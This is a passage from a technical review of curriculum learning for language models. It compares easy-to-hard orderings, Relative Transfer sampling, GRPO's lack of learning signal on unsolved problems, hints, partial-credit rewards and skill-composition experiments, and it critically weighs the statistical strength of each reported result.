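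Zhu and colleagues attribute the result to forgetting. Each new block can overwrite what the model learned in the last one, and the model uses some of its training budget adjusting to the change. More blocks mean more such changes, which fits the ranking. Their test also covered the whole range from easy to hard, so it penalised a model for losing early skills. The curricula did help on the harder stories, so someone who cares only about a hard target task might prefer the schedule that lost this comparison. The evidence is thin, since they ran each schedule only once and did not test the comparison on a larger model.

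Mordig and colleagues' models showed no sign of forgetting on the chain problems. After training that ended with five-step chains, they still solved 98 to 100 percent of the one-step chains, the same as after random sampling. A five-step chain contains one-step calculations, so training on long chains presumably also maintains the ability to solve short ones. The stories should be similar, since tracking an object through six events includes tracking it through three. But Zhu and colleagues' model was much smaller and was trained only on these stories, which may have made its skills easier to overwrite.

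### Measuring transfer between difficulty levels

Ding and Ye (2026), in *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics*, tried to predict when this kind of forgetting will occur. They first compared three schedules for SFT of Qwen2.5-1.5B on three tasks, with equal budgets. They measured difficulty by the number of blank cells in Sudoku, the number of reasoning steps in iGSM (synthetic arithmetic word problems), and how often a GPT model solved each problem in KodCode (Python programming problems).

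| Task | Easy to hard | Half curriculum, half random | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 0.205 | 0.190 | 0.164 |
| iGSM | 0.350 | 0.390 | 0.353 |
| Code | 0.580 | 0.582 | 0.607 |

Curriculum order scored higher than random order on Sudoku, the same on iGSM and lower on code. Only the Sudoku difference is unlikely to be noise. The Sudoku test has 1,000 puzzles, and the gap of 4.1 points is about 2.4 times the standard error of the difference. The other two tests have 200 problems each, so differences of nearly five points could easily arise by chance. Some of the scores, such as 0.353, can't come from a single pass over 200 problems and may be averages of several runs, but averaging doesn't remove the uncertainty from having so few problems.

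To explain the pattern, Ding and Ye work out how a training step on one level changes the error on another. Let Lᵢ be the model's error, or loss, on level i. The gradient gᵢ is a list of numbers, one per weight, showing how fast that loss rises as each weight increases. A step of gradient descent on level j changes the weights from w to w − ηgⱼ, where η is the learning rate. For a small step, the loss on level i becomes approximately

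Lᵢ(w − ηgⱼ) ≈ Lᵢ(w) − η(gᵢ · gⱼ).

The dot product gᵢ · gⱼ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. A step on level j therefore lowers the loss on level i by about η(gᵢ · gⱼ), while a step on level i itself would lower it by η(gᵢ · gᵢ). Ding and Ye call the ratio of the two Relative Transfer:

Re(i, j) = (gᵢ · gⱼ) / (gᵢ · gᵢ).

Suppose a model has only two weights, the gradient for easy problems is (2, 1) and the gradient for hard problems is (3, −1). Their dot product is 2 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 5. The easy gradient's dot product with itself is also 5, so Re(easy, hard) = 1, and a step on hard problems lowers the easy loss as much as a step on easy problems would. The hard gradient's dot product with itself is 10, so Re(hard, easy) = 0.5, and a step on easy problems lowers the hard loss half as much as a step on hard problems would. If the hard gradient were (−1, 1) instead,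 the dot product would be −1 and Re(easy, hard) would be −0.2. Each step on hard problems would then undo some of what the model had learned about easy ones.

Ding and Ye found that training on the hardest Sudoku level transferred strongly to all the easier ones, so a curriculum can finish on the hardest puzzles without losing much. Transfer was much weaker on iGSM and code, where they expect a model to need more replay of earlier levels.

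This explains why finishing on hard Sudoku puzzles does little harm, but not why starting with easy ones would help. If a model learns nearly everything from hard puzzles that it would learn from easy ones, training only on hard puzzles might have worked as well as the curriculum, but Ding and Ye did not report that comparison. Three tasks are also too few to show that transfer predicts which schedule works better, especially when two of the three comparisons are so close.

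The measure is an approximation. It assumes plain gradient descent, whereas Ding and Ye trained with AdamW, which rescales the step for each weight. It depends on the size of the gradients as well as their direction. Doubling the hard gradient in the example would double Re(easy, hard), because a larger gradient means a larger step.

### A sampler that adjusts the mixture

Ding and Ye turned the measure into a schedule that changes during training. It moves through the levels in order, but every 25 steps it estimates Relative Transfer from eight examples per level and resets the mixture:

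1. Find the levels that benefit little from practice on the current one, meaning those with a Relative Transfer below 0.5.
2. Average the Relative Transfer of those levels. The higher this average, R, the more training stays on the current level, whose share is 1 / (1 + exp(−α(R − β))), where α and β are settings.
3. Divide the rest of the training among the levels from the first step, with the most going to those that benefit least.
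4. Move some training to a harder level if the Relative Transfer between it and the current level exceeds 0.85.

The sampler beat the best fixed schedule for each task, scoring 0.231 against 0.205 on Sudoku, 0.428 against 0.390 on iGSM and 0.619 against 0.607 on code. Each gain is less than one and a half times its standard error, so none is convincing alone. The gain on code also depends on the settings. When Ding and Ye lowered the last threshold from 0.85 to 0.55, the code score fell to 0.598, below the score for random order.

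Larger models give better evidence. The sampler beat the best fixed schedule in all six further tests, which used two Qwen models and a Llama model on Sudoku and iGSM. The gain for Qwen2.5-7B on Sudoku, from 0.438 to 0.497, is over twice its standard error. The Llama model's score on iGSM rose from 0.673 to 0.875, a gain far too large to be explained by chance variation in the test problems. However, this result is an outlier, as no other gain exceeds six points.

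The sampler changes the mixture of data as well as the order, so its gain could come from better proportions alone. Training on the same overall proportions in random order would show whether the order also matters.

### Ten ways to sort mathematics problems

A shuffled baseline can do badly by chance, and the conclusion can depend on how the experimenter defines difficulty. Both issues affect *What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (2025), in which Jia, Zhang and colleagues sorted the same 20,000 mathematics problems by ten measures from five families. They ran SFT on base versions of Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions.

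| Family | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Problem difficulty | Reasoning steps, complexity of the symbols, difficulty of understanding the question, or how often the model solves it |
| Surprisal | How improbable the model finds the words of its own solution |
| Confidence margin | The gap between the model's first and second choice for each token |
| Predictive uncertainty | How widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens |
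| Decision variability | How much the model's success varies between attempts |

Surprisal uses perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. If a model gives every token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4. Decision variability is p(1 − p), where p is the share of attempts that succeed. It peaks at 0.25 for a problem the model solves half the time and falls to 0.09 for one it solves nine times in ten. Sorting by decision variability therefore separates problems with unpredictable outcomes from those the model usually solves or usually fails.

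Jia and colleagues sorted the training data by each measure, in ascending and descending order, and compared the results on five tests with those from shuffled training. These rows show the results on two of the tests for the orders based on reasoning steps. GSM8K has grade-school word problems, and MATH has harder competition problems.

| Order | Gemma, GSM8K | Mistral, GSM8K | Llama, GSM8K | Gemma, MATH | Mistral, MATH | Llama, MATH |
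|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 53.5 | 60.4 | 62.5 | 21.7 | 18.8 | 18.6 |
| Fewest steps first | 54.3 | 59.8 | 60.4 | 25.8 | 16.4 | 21.9 |
| Most steps first | 56.1 | 65.6 | 70.9 | 19.5 | 17.6 | 20.3 |

Each test has 512 problems. The standard error of a score p is √(p(1 − p)/512), which is 2.2 points at 50 percent and 1.8 points at 20 percent. The standard error of the difference between two scores is about 1.4 times as large, or roughly 3 points, though somewhat less if both models tend to fail on the same problems. A gain of 3 points is therefore weak evidence. Each of the three models is also compared with shuffled training for 20 orders on five tests, which makes 300 comparisons. Even if order never mattered, about 15 of these would show a difference of more than two standard errors.

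Jia and colleagues conclude that order can change results substantially but that no single curriculum works best everywhere. The second claim is well supported, but the first is harder to judge because every comparison for a given model uses the same shuffled run. On ASDiv, another set of simple word problems, 52 of the 60 sorted runs beat shuffled training, whichever way the problems were sorted. On MATH, none of Mistral's 20 sorted runs beat shuffled training, and 19 did worse. Perhaps any sorting helps with simple problems and harms Mistral on hard ones, but it is at least as likely that a few shuffled runs happened to score low on ASDiv or high on MATH.

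Comparing ascending with descending order does not depend on the shared baseline. The clearest difference is for Llama on GSM8K, which scored 10.5 points higher when training started with the problems that need the most steps than when it started with those that need the fewest. When Jia and colleagues repeated the experiment with a coarser order, dividing the problems into three groups and shuffling within each, the difference was 5.7 points in the same direction. Mistral also scored higher when the problems with the most steps came first, by 5.9 points in the first experiment and 3.1 in the second. These results are the paper's best evidence that order matters, and they count against starting with easy problems. Gemma showed no consistent difference on the same test.

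Two details make these results less certain. Jia and colleagues kept the version of each model with the lowest validation loss, so the versions they compared may have had different amounts of training. Mistral also got the same scores on all five tests, to the hundredth of a point, whether the data was ordered by ascending success rate or ascending decision variability. The two orders would be the same if Mistral never solved a problem more than half the time, but that seems unlikely, so one row of scores may be a copy of the other.

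### Unfamiliar solutions first

*Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, reports the largest effect of order. The researchers started with a 30-billion-weight model that was already good at science and mathematics. They used SFT to teach it to write careful proofs, with solutions from a stronger model as examples. In each pass over the data, they put the solutions with the highest perplexity first, so the model began with the text it predicted least well.

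| Order of the solutions | AnswerBench | AMO-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Highest perplexity first | 55.8 | 40.0 |
| Random | 39.5 | 31.0 |
| Lowest perplexity first | 24.3 | 15.0 |

Both tests use olympiad-style problems with answers that a program can check. These numbers come from trial runs that used a different data mixture from the final model's, but a spread of more than 30 points on AnswerBench is hard to dismiss.

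The model had scored 69.2 on AnswerBench before this training, so every order made it worse at finding answers. Li and colleagues accepted a temporary loss because they wanted better proofs and planned to follow SFT with RL. They argue that the model should adapt to unfamiliar reasoning first and consolidate on familiar examples afterwards. Ending each pass with solutions close to the model's own style may have pulled it back towards reasoning that already worked. With random order, 7.3 percent of its AnswerBench outputs ran into the length limit, often a sign of repetitive reasoning, compared with 0.3 percent with high perplexity first.

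Jia and colleagues' results seem to contradict this. When they sorted the data by the perplexity of the whole solution, Gemma and Llama did better on all five tests with the lowest perplexity first. But they measured perplexity on solutions the model had written itself, so a high value meant high uncertainty about its own answer. Li and colleagues measured it on another model's solutions, where a high value can just mean an unfamiliar style. Li and colleagues' model also had strong existing skills to lose, while the base models in Jia and colleagues' study were still learning to solve such problems.

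### Different controls, different conclusions

Whether a curriculum appears to help also depends on what it is compared with. Zhu and colleagues point out that several papers reporting gains from RL curricula, including the one that introduced the E2H scheduler, did not hold the total training budget constant. Comparing a curriculum with hard-only training also combines the effect of order with the benefit of including easy examples at all. In Ran-Milo and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, that benefit was far larger than any order effect in Mordig and colleagues' accuracy tables.

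In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026), a 31-million-weight model learned from text sorted by a difficulty score. Late in training, it was more accurate when the text ran from the lowest score to the highest than when the order was random, and reversing the order removed this advantage. The direction of the sorting therefore mattered, at least for a very small model that started from random weights.

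The choice of checkpoint can affect whether a curriculum beats random order. *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) compares a curriculum with one random order of the same examples over five training steps, each lasting several epochs. Random order matched or beat the curriculum's best score at three of the five steps. But at one step where the curriculum led, its average over all the epochs was 0.215, compared with 0.142 for random order. That curriculum would be less useful to someone who can test every checkpoint and keep the best than to someone who has to stop at a fixed point.

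All of these experiments sort examples of one task or one broad kind of material, so none tests a subtask curriculum such as T5's. Relative Transfer could be useful for such a curriculum because its formula works for any two sets of examples. Measuring it between clues and scrambled words during T5's training would show whether practice on one lowered or raised the loss on the other. It would therefore show how much replay each subtask needed, which Rozner and colleagues had to set by hand.

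## Does starting with easier problems help when the hard ones earn no reward?

Mordig and colleagues found no benefit from ordering problems by difficulty, but their models could already solve many of the training problems, so RL had correct answers to reward from the start, whichever problems came first. When a model almost never solves the target task, RL has little to reinforce, and easier problems may be the only ones that earn a reward.

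### Why GRPO learns nothing when every attempt fails

GRPO reinforces answers that score above their group's average. It computes an advantage for each answer i from its reward rᵢ, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose one of eight attempts is correct. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the correct answer has an advantage of about 2.6 and each wrong one about −0.4. If all eight attempts are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the problem contributes nothing to the update. The same happens when all eight are correct. Some versions of GRPO leave out the standard deviation, but a group of failures still produces no update. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) uses one of these versions to explain this effect.

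The model learns only from mixed groups of attempts, which contain at least one right and one wrong answer. If it solves a problem with probability p, a group of G attempts is mixed with probability 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

| Chance of solving the problem | Mixed groups of eight attempts |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 7.7% |
| 1 in 5 | 83% |
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 99 in 100 | 7.7% |

Larger groups can help, but they take a lot of compute. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, increasing the number of attempts from eight to 64 raises the chance of a mixed group to only about 6 percent.

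Tasks with many steps easily become this hard. A model with an even chance of getting each of ten steps right completes all ten about once in 1,000 attempts. It solves a two-step version one time in four, and about 90 percent of its groups then contain both correct and incorrect attempts. Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, proved a related result under simplified assumptions. If a task has n steps and the model gets each one right with probability p, the ratio of the useful part of the update to the random noise is proportional to p^(n/2). With an even chance at each step, adding two steps halves this ratio.

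Problems that earn no reward are common. Qu and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, 32 attempts at each problem in a public collection of mathematics problems, and it failed every attempt on more than half of them. SFT avoids this difficulty because its training data includes the solutions.

### Four schedules from easy to hard

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning*, Parashar, Gui and colleagues (2025) designed E2H ("easy to hard") Reasoner to deal with hard problems that earn no reward. They divided the training problems into four difficulty levels and kept a fifth, harder level for an out-of-distribution test.

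| Level | Blocksworld: moves in the plan | Countdown: numbers to combine | MATH: official level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Easy | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Medium | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Hard | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Test only | 8 | 6 | 5 |

In Blocksworld, the model plans how to rearrange blocks into a given configuration. In Countdown, it combines numbers using arithmetic to reach a target. For problem sets without difficulty labels, Parashar and colleagues grouped the questions by how often a model got them wrong in 20 attempts.

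A schedule determines what share of the training each level receives at step t of T. Number the K levels from 0, for trivial, to K − 1. The four schedules are:

- traditional, which trains on one level at a time, so that level k has a share of 1 between two fixed steps and 0 otherwise;
- balanced, which gives every level a share of 1/K throughout and is the same as mixed training;
- cosine, which gives level k the weight α(K − k − 1) + (1 − α)k, where α = ½(1 + cos(πt/T));
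- Gaussian, which gives level k the weight exp(−(x − k)² / 2σ²), where x = (t/T)^β × (K − 1).

Dividing the cosine and Gaussian weights by their sum gives each level's share of the training. With four levels, the cosine weights start at 3, 2, 1 and 0, so half of the training goes to trivial problems and none to hard ones. The shares are equal halfway through, and by the end they have reversed.

The Gaussian schedule trains most on levels near a position x, which moves from the trivial level to the hard one. The setting σ controls how widely the training spreads around x, and β controls how x moves. When β is below 1, x moves quickly past the easy levels.

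For example, with four levels and β and σ both set to 0.5, x is √0.25 × 3 = 1.5 a quarter of the way through training, midway between easy and medium. Those two levels each have a weight of exp(−0.5²/0.5), or 0.607, while trivial and hard each have a weight of exp(−1.5²/0.5), or 0.011. Dividing each weight by their sum gives shares of about 1, 49, 49 and 1 percent, from trivial to hard. At the same point in training, x would be 2.1, just past medium, if β were 0.25, and 1.1, close to easy, if β were 0.75.

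### Countdown and Blocksworld

The table shows how Qwen2.5-1.5B did on the hardest training level and on the level beyond it, as percentages of problems solved.

| Training | Blocksworld, 6 moves | Blocksworld, 8 moves | Countdown, 5 numbers | Countdown, 6 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Hard-only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 18.1 | 6.5 |
| Balanced (mixed) | 26.3 | 5.3 | 18.1 | 9.2 |
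| Traditional | 5.8 | 0.7 | 31.5 | 12.6 |
| Cosine | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.8 | 6.4 |
| Gaussian, β = 0.25, σ = 0.75 | 32.9 | 7.3 | 18.9 | 7.3 |
| Gaussian, β = 0.5, σ = 0.5 | 10.5 | 0.7 | 41.0 | 19.2 |
| Gaussian, β = 0.75, σ = 0.25 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 17.1 | 10.2 |

Blocksworld is a clear case of missing reward. Before training, the model solved 4 percent of the one-move puzzles and none of the longer ones, and training only on the hard puzzles left its score on them at zero. Parashar and colleagues also added the easier levels one at a time, using mixed training. Adding only four-move puzzles didn't help with the six-move ones. Adding two-move puzzles as well brought the four-move score to 15.5 percent but left the six-move score at zero. The model learned to solve six-move puzzles only when they added one-move puzzles, which it could already solve sometimes. It then solved 21.1 percent of the six-move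 puzzles, although another table in the paper gives 26.3 percent for what appears to be the same training.

On Countdown, hard-only training raised the score on five-number problems from 0.1 to 18.1 percent, so the model must have found some correct answers by sampling. Mixing in easier problems left that score unchanged, but the best Gaussian schedule raised it to 41.0 percent. That schedule gives about 13 percent of the training to trivial problems, 23 to easy, 36 to medium and 28 to hard, while mixed training gives 25 percent to each. This modest change in the mixture probably can't explain a score more than twice as high, which suggests that the timing of the problems mattered.

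However, the headline results use the best of the three Gaussian settings for each task. The best setting for Countdown did much worse than mixed training when used on Blocksworld, and the best setting for Blocksworld did about as well as mixed training when used on Countdown. Someone who had to choose one setting in advance could expect a smaller gain.

Zhu and colleagues' criticism of unequal training budgets may not apply to Blocksworld, because Parashar and colleagues report 12,800 training samples for every method whose samples they counted. Longer answers could still have made some runs use more compute.

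The cosine schedule allows a stricter test of order because, over the whole run, it gives each level 3,200 samples, the same as mixed training. On six-move Blocksworld puzzles, the cosine schedule scored zero with both Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B, while mixed training scored 26.3 and 38.9 percent. With Qwen2.5-3B, the cosine schedule scored 52.0 percent and mixed training about 38 percent. The cosine schedule also scored 1.3 to 5.6 points higher on the hardest MATH level with all three models. Training on the same data in an easy-to-hard order can therefore help or do serious harm, even when the hard problems initially earn almost no reward.

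With a slightly stronger model, hard-only training beat the best Gaussian schedule on long puzzles. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B solved 1 percent of the six-move puzzles. If it succeeded about as often when sampling, nearly 8 percent of its groups contained both successes and failures. After hard-only training, it solved 72.4 percent of the six-move puzzles and 48.3 percent of the eight-move puzzles. With the best Gaussian schedule, it solved 53.3 percent and 23.2 percent. Once the model had a little reward to learn from, the time spent on shorter plans seems to have been mostly wasted. But the hard-only model solved only half of the one-move puzzles, so it isn't the better choice for someone who needs to solve puzzles of every length.

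The Countdown results for Qwen2.5-3B are hard to use because they differ between tables. Mixed training scores 41.7 percent on problems with five numbers in one table and 23.6 percent in another.

### Does the easy material have to fade out?

Parashar and colleagues conclude that easy problems are important early on but that training must then phase them out to prevent overfitting. They use "overfitting" to mean that a model that reliably earns rewards on trivial problems may settle into short answers that work only on those problems. Llama 3.2 3B did something like this under the traditional schedule, ending up able to solve every one-move Blocksworld puzzle but none of the longer ones.

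The Gaussian schedules also did better on six-move puzzles the sooner they left the trivial level. The fastest scored 32.9 percent, the middle one 10.5 percent and the slowest 2.0 percent. Yet mixed training, which keeps a quarter of its samples trivial until the end, beat every schedule except the fastest Gaussian one. The harm therefore seems to come from concentrating on trivial problems early rather than from continuing to include them.

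The settings differ in other ways besides fading. The fastest setting has the widest spread, so it includes harder problems from the start, and it also spends more of its budget on them. To isolate fading, one could run the same schedule twice and keep a small share of trivial problems until the end in only one run.

### New solutions or more frequent ones?

A model can score higher after RL just by more often finding answers it could already find occasionally, so a higher score doesn't prove that it can solve new problems. Researchers test for this by allowing many attempts at each problem and counting it as solved if any attempt succeeds. This score is called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts.

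Parashar and colleagues report that E2H models beat the original models even at large k. They also trained models on MATH and gave them 32 attempts at each problem in harder competition sets. On the 2024 AIME, an American competition, Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 16.7 percent with either E2H schedule and 10.0 percent with ordinary GRPO, a difference of two problems out of 30. On OlympiadBench, another set of competition problems, E2H raised the share solved from 33.3 to about 40 percent for Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 22.0 to between 28.6 and 30.0 percent for Llama 3.2 3B.

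*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) counts the training problems that a model can't solve in 256 attempts. For Qwen2.5-7B, that count fell from 61 of 1,948 before training to 51 after three rounds of curriculum RL, while the number of problems that were easy for it rose from 24 to 736. Most of its improvement was therefore on problems it could already solve sometimes. The instruction-tuned version improved more on the hardest problems, with the number unsolved falling from 113 to 41 after one round.

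### What the sample bound assumes

Parashar and colleagues also derive a condition under which a curriculum needs fewer samples than training directly on the target task. Let M be the number of samples that the final stage needs. They assume that each earlier stage can tolerate a larger error than the next, by a factor e, and is easier to estimate, by a factor l. Here e is a free setting, not the mathematical constant. Each earlier stage then needs fewer samples than the next by a factor of (el)², so K stages need at most

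M × (1 + 1/(el)² + 1/(el)⁴ + … + 1/(el)^(2(K − 1))).

Direct training needs m × M samples, where m is greater than 1, so the curriculum needs fewer samples if the sum in brackets is less than m. The paper's example has three stages, el = 1.4 and m = 1.8. The sum is then 1 + 0.51 + 0.26 = 1.77, so the guaranteed saving is less than 2 percent of the samples.

The bigger weakness is that m is an assumption. The derivation doesn't prove that direct training needs more samples, or how many more. Bu and colleagues did prove a large gap, but for a much narrower task. The bound also includes an error that depends on how much the earlier tasks differ from the target task, and extra samples can't remove it. The bound applies to RL that estimates the value of each action with a linear function, which GRPO doesn't do.

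As empirical support, Parashar and colleagues cite a Gaussian schedule that used only 3,580 hard samples, compared with 12,800 in hard-only training. The schedule used fewer hard samples but the same amount of training, since both runs used 12,800 samples in total.

### Are half-solved problems the best ones to train on?

The arithmetic of mixed groups suggests always training on problems that the model solves about half the time. Parashar and colleagues tested a method of this kind, Self-Evolve, with Qwen2.5-1.5B. It scored 13.8 percent on six-move Blocksworld puzzles, well below mixed training, and 17.8 percent on five-number Countdown, about the same as mixed training.

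Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, tested the rule more directly on GSM8K's grade-school word problems, again with Qwen2.5-1.5B. They sampled eight answers to each problem during training and updated the model only if the number of correct answers fell within a chosen range. The scores are averages over three runs.

| Training | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Standard GRPO on all problems | 64.4 |
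| Fixed easy-to-hard order | 65.2 |
| Only problems with 3–5 correct answers | 64.5 |
| Stages from 5–7 correct answers down to 2–4 | 65.9 |
| The same, followed by a stage with 1–3 | 64.1 |

Training only on half-solved problems guarantees that every group is mixed, but it did no better than standard GRPO. Moving on to somewhat harder problems beat standard GRPO by 1.5 points, or about 20 of the 1,319 test problems. One more step up in difficulty removed the gain in all three runs. The share of mixed groups is therefore a poor guide to final accuracy, at least when reward is plentiful, as it was for this model, which solved about 66 percent of its training problems before training began.

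A problem's difficulty also changes during training, so labels made beforehand go out of date. Li, Chen and Lu followed 1,495 problems through a standard GRPO run. Of the 270 problems of medium difficulty at the start, only 56 still were at the end. Even so, a fixed easy-to-hard order beat standard GRPO in each of the three runs, by about 0.8 points. The problems had mostly kept their difficulty ranking, which is all that a fixed order uses.

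### When easy problems get in the way

Qu and colleagues used much harder problems and reached nearly the opposite conclusion about easy ones. They collected mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all of 128 attempts. They then trained the model with GRPO, either on 256 of these problems alone or on those 256 together with easier problems that it solved about 30 percent of the time. The first two results columns are for the hard training problems, and the last is for the 2025 AIME.

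| Training problems | Hard set, 1 attempt | Hard set, 16 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 |
| 256 hard | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | 8.2 | 23.8 | 57.2 |
| 256 hard, 1,000 easy | 2.2 | 25.1 | 61.9 |
| 256 hard, with hints | 15.5 | 42.5 | 53.1 |
| 256 hard, with hints, 1,000 easy | 14.0 | 36.4 | 62.0 |

Adding easy problems made the model worse on the hard set and better on the AIME. Qu and colleagues attribute the harm to ray interference, the tendency of RL to keep improving on problems that already earn reward while hindering progress on those that don't. Dilution may explain part of the harm, since only a fifth of the pool is hard once it includes 1,000 easy problems. But when they trained on just one easy and one hard problem, an unrelated easy problem greatly slowed progress on the hard one, while a closely related one did much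 less harm. The model had initially found the two easy problems equally easy.

Easy problems may have helped so much in Blocksworld because a six-move plan uses the same kinds of moves as a one-move plan, so practice on one applies directly to the other. Ran-Milo and colleagues' arithmetic problems, where easy examples also helped a great deal, have the same structure. By contrast, training on an algebra problem may do little to help a model solve an unrelated geometry problem.

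The hard problems also earned a little reward. At a success rate of 0.6 percent, about one group in 20 contains both successes and failures, which was enough for hard-only training to get started.

### Hints and partial credit

The table's rows with hints show Qu and colleagues' own method, POPE. It gives the model the beginning of a reference solution and an instruction to continue from there. For each hard problem, they look for the shortest opening that leads to at least one success. If none does, they use a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution. Half of the hard training examples include the hint. Training makes the model's own successful continuations more likely, but doesn't train it to reproduce the hint.

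A hint turns a hard problem into an easier one with the same ending. POPE therefore works like the hint curriculum that Bu and colleagues analysed, except that it keeps the hint's length fixed. The method is useful only if the skill carries over to problems without hints. Qu and colleagues suggest that it does because the model often revisits earlier steps, including those in the hint. When they told the model not to repeat or refer to the hint, it did better on problems with hints and worse on those without, as expected if this explanation is correct.

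Imitating the same reference solutions with SFT reached only 2.0 percent on the hard set and lowered the AIME score to 33.9 percent, so the solutions were evidently more useful as starting points than as examples to imitate.

Fu and colleagues use reference solutions in another way, to give partial credit. In their method, progressive point matching, a language model first breaks the reference solution into a list of intermediate results. A second model, acting as a judge, counts how many of them an attempt has reached. Each attempt is cut into segments, and the reward for a segment is the increase in that count:

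reward for a segment = results reached by its end − results reached before it.

An attempt that gets three of five results and then goes wrong still earns three points. An attempt that reaches the right answer by another route earns all five points, because a later result also earns credit for the earlier ones it makes unnecessary. Without this rule, the model could score higher by collecting intermediate results than by solving the problem.

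Fu and colleagues compared the two methods on 382 problems from Qu and colleagues' hard collection, again using Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They trained and tested the model on the same problems, limiting each attempt to about 4,000 tokens in training and 16,000 in testing.

| Method | Solved in 1 attempt (%) | Solved in 8 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| GRPO | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| Rewarding logically correct steps | 0.9 | 5.4 |
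| POPE | 1.2 | 6.3 |
| Progressive point matching | 3.5 | 14.8 |

Ordinary GRPO made no progress, and only about 0.2 percent of its attempts were usable for training, compared with around 95 percent under progressive point matching. The comparison may be unfair to POPE. Fu and colleagues chose problems that the model could solve at least once when given ten paragraphs of the solution, but their POPE runs supplied only one. The scores also come from the training problems, so they measure how well each method overcomes missing reward, not how well the trained model generalises.

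Partial credit is less useful when reward isn't scarce. On synthetic word problems with eight operations, training with ordinary rewards scored 68.4 percent, while progressive point matching, which gives partial credit, scored 65.2 percent. With 24 operations, ordinary rewards scored 9.1 percent and progressive point matching scored 19.1 percent.

Hints and partial credit both require a reference solution for every hard problem, whereas a curriculum requires easier problems, which a model can sometimes write. For cryptic clues, the explanations on crossword blogs could provide the reference solutions. A hint might reveal the definition, and partial credit might reward a model for finding the definition, the indicator and the letters, even if its final answer is wrong.

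### What developers say they do

Developers of larger models often order their RL problems by difficulty, but their published descriptions seldom show how much this contributes. According to Parashar and colleagues, the reports on Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5 and Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron describe curricula that switch from easy to hard problems after a fixed number of steps. *ToolSample* (2025) credits the Kimi team with showing that choosing problems by difficulty works at scale, but gives no figures. Neither paper mentions a comparison showing how much the curriculum helped Llama-Nemotron. Parashar and colleagues' traditional schedule imitates these two curricula on small models. On six-move Blocksworld puzzles, it did much worse than mixed training with Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B, but slightly better with Qwen2.5-3B.

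More recent recipes tend to measure difficulty by the model's own success rate. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a stage in which every type of problem starts at a difficulty that the model solves half the time. The training program then adjusts the difficulty as the model improves. The report justifies this schedule by the arithmetic of mixed groups but doesn't describe a test against another schedule. Li, Chen and Lu's results are a reason to run that comparison.

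*Aryabhata 2* (2026) describes training a model for science and mathematics on questions sorted by how many of four attempts were correct. Questions with four correct attempts count as trivial, and the developers drop nearly all of them after a first phase that teaches the answer format. They save questions with no correct attempts for the third phase. This paper too describes its method without comparing it with an alternative. Four attempts also measure difficulty only roughly, because a question that the model solves 30 percent of the time has a 24 percent chance of landing in the hardest group.

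*Zephyrus-R1* (2026) compares training a model to write weather reports with and without a subtask curriculum. In the curriculum, the model trains by RL first on component skills, such as getting data by running code, and then on complete reports. The alternative skips the first stage but is otherwise the same. With a 4-billion-weight model, 2.4 percent of requests to run code failed after the curriculum, compared with 21.5 percent without it. With 27 billion weights, the failure rates were 0.3 and 0.9 percent. The first stage gave the curriculum runs extra training, which could explain part of the gain. The failure rate measures one of the component skills, not the quality of the finished report.

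## Do language models combine skills that were taught separately?

The *Zephyrus-R1* comparison showed that a model ran code more reliably after practising that skill. For a subtask curriculum to work, the model must also combine its component skills, and practising each one alone may not teach that. Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* with a design similar to the T5 crossword curriculum. They trained a model first on two component skills, then on a task that needs both.

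### Recalling facts and reading them

Cheng and colleagues studied two skills, recalling facts learned in training and reading new facts from a text in the prompt. They wrote 10,000 biographies for each skill, all about invented people so that a model couldn't have learned any of the facts in pretraining. Half of the people appear in both sets.

A combined question requires both facts given in the prompt and facts the model has to recall. One such question asks for "the occupation of the business partner of Global View's chief editor". The prompt says that the editor is Amina Khan, and the model has to recall that her business partner is Ben Carter. Each question links two to five facts in this way.

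The test questions have three levels of novelty, based on the sequence of relations (here chief editor, business partner, occupation):

- familiar sequence: training included the same sequence, with different people;
- new sequence: training questions included every relation, but never in this order;
- new relation: at least one relation never appeared in a training question.

The table shows how Qwen2.5-1.5B did on the combined task after SFT, as percentages of correct answers.

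| SFT on | Familiar sequence | New sequence | New relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two components | 35.2 | 28.2 | 24.1 |
| The combined task | 90.3 | 76.3 | 18.4 |

The hard-only model did far better on questions that resembled its training data. On new relations, it did worse than the model that had never trained on a combined question, even though it had trained on about twice as many examples. Another table in the paper gives 7.8 percent instead of 18.4 percent for what appears to be the same model, which would make the drop larger.

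### What RL added to each starting point

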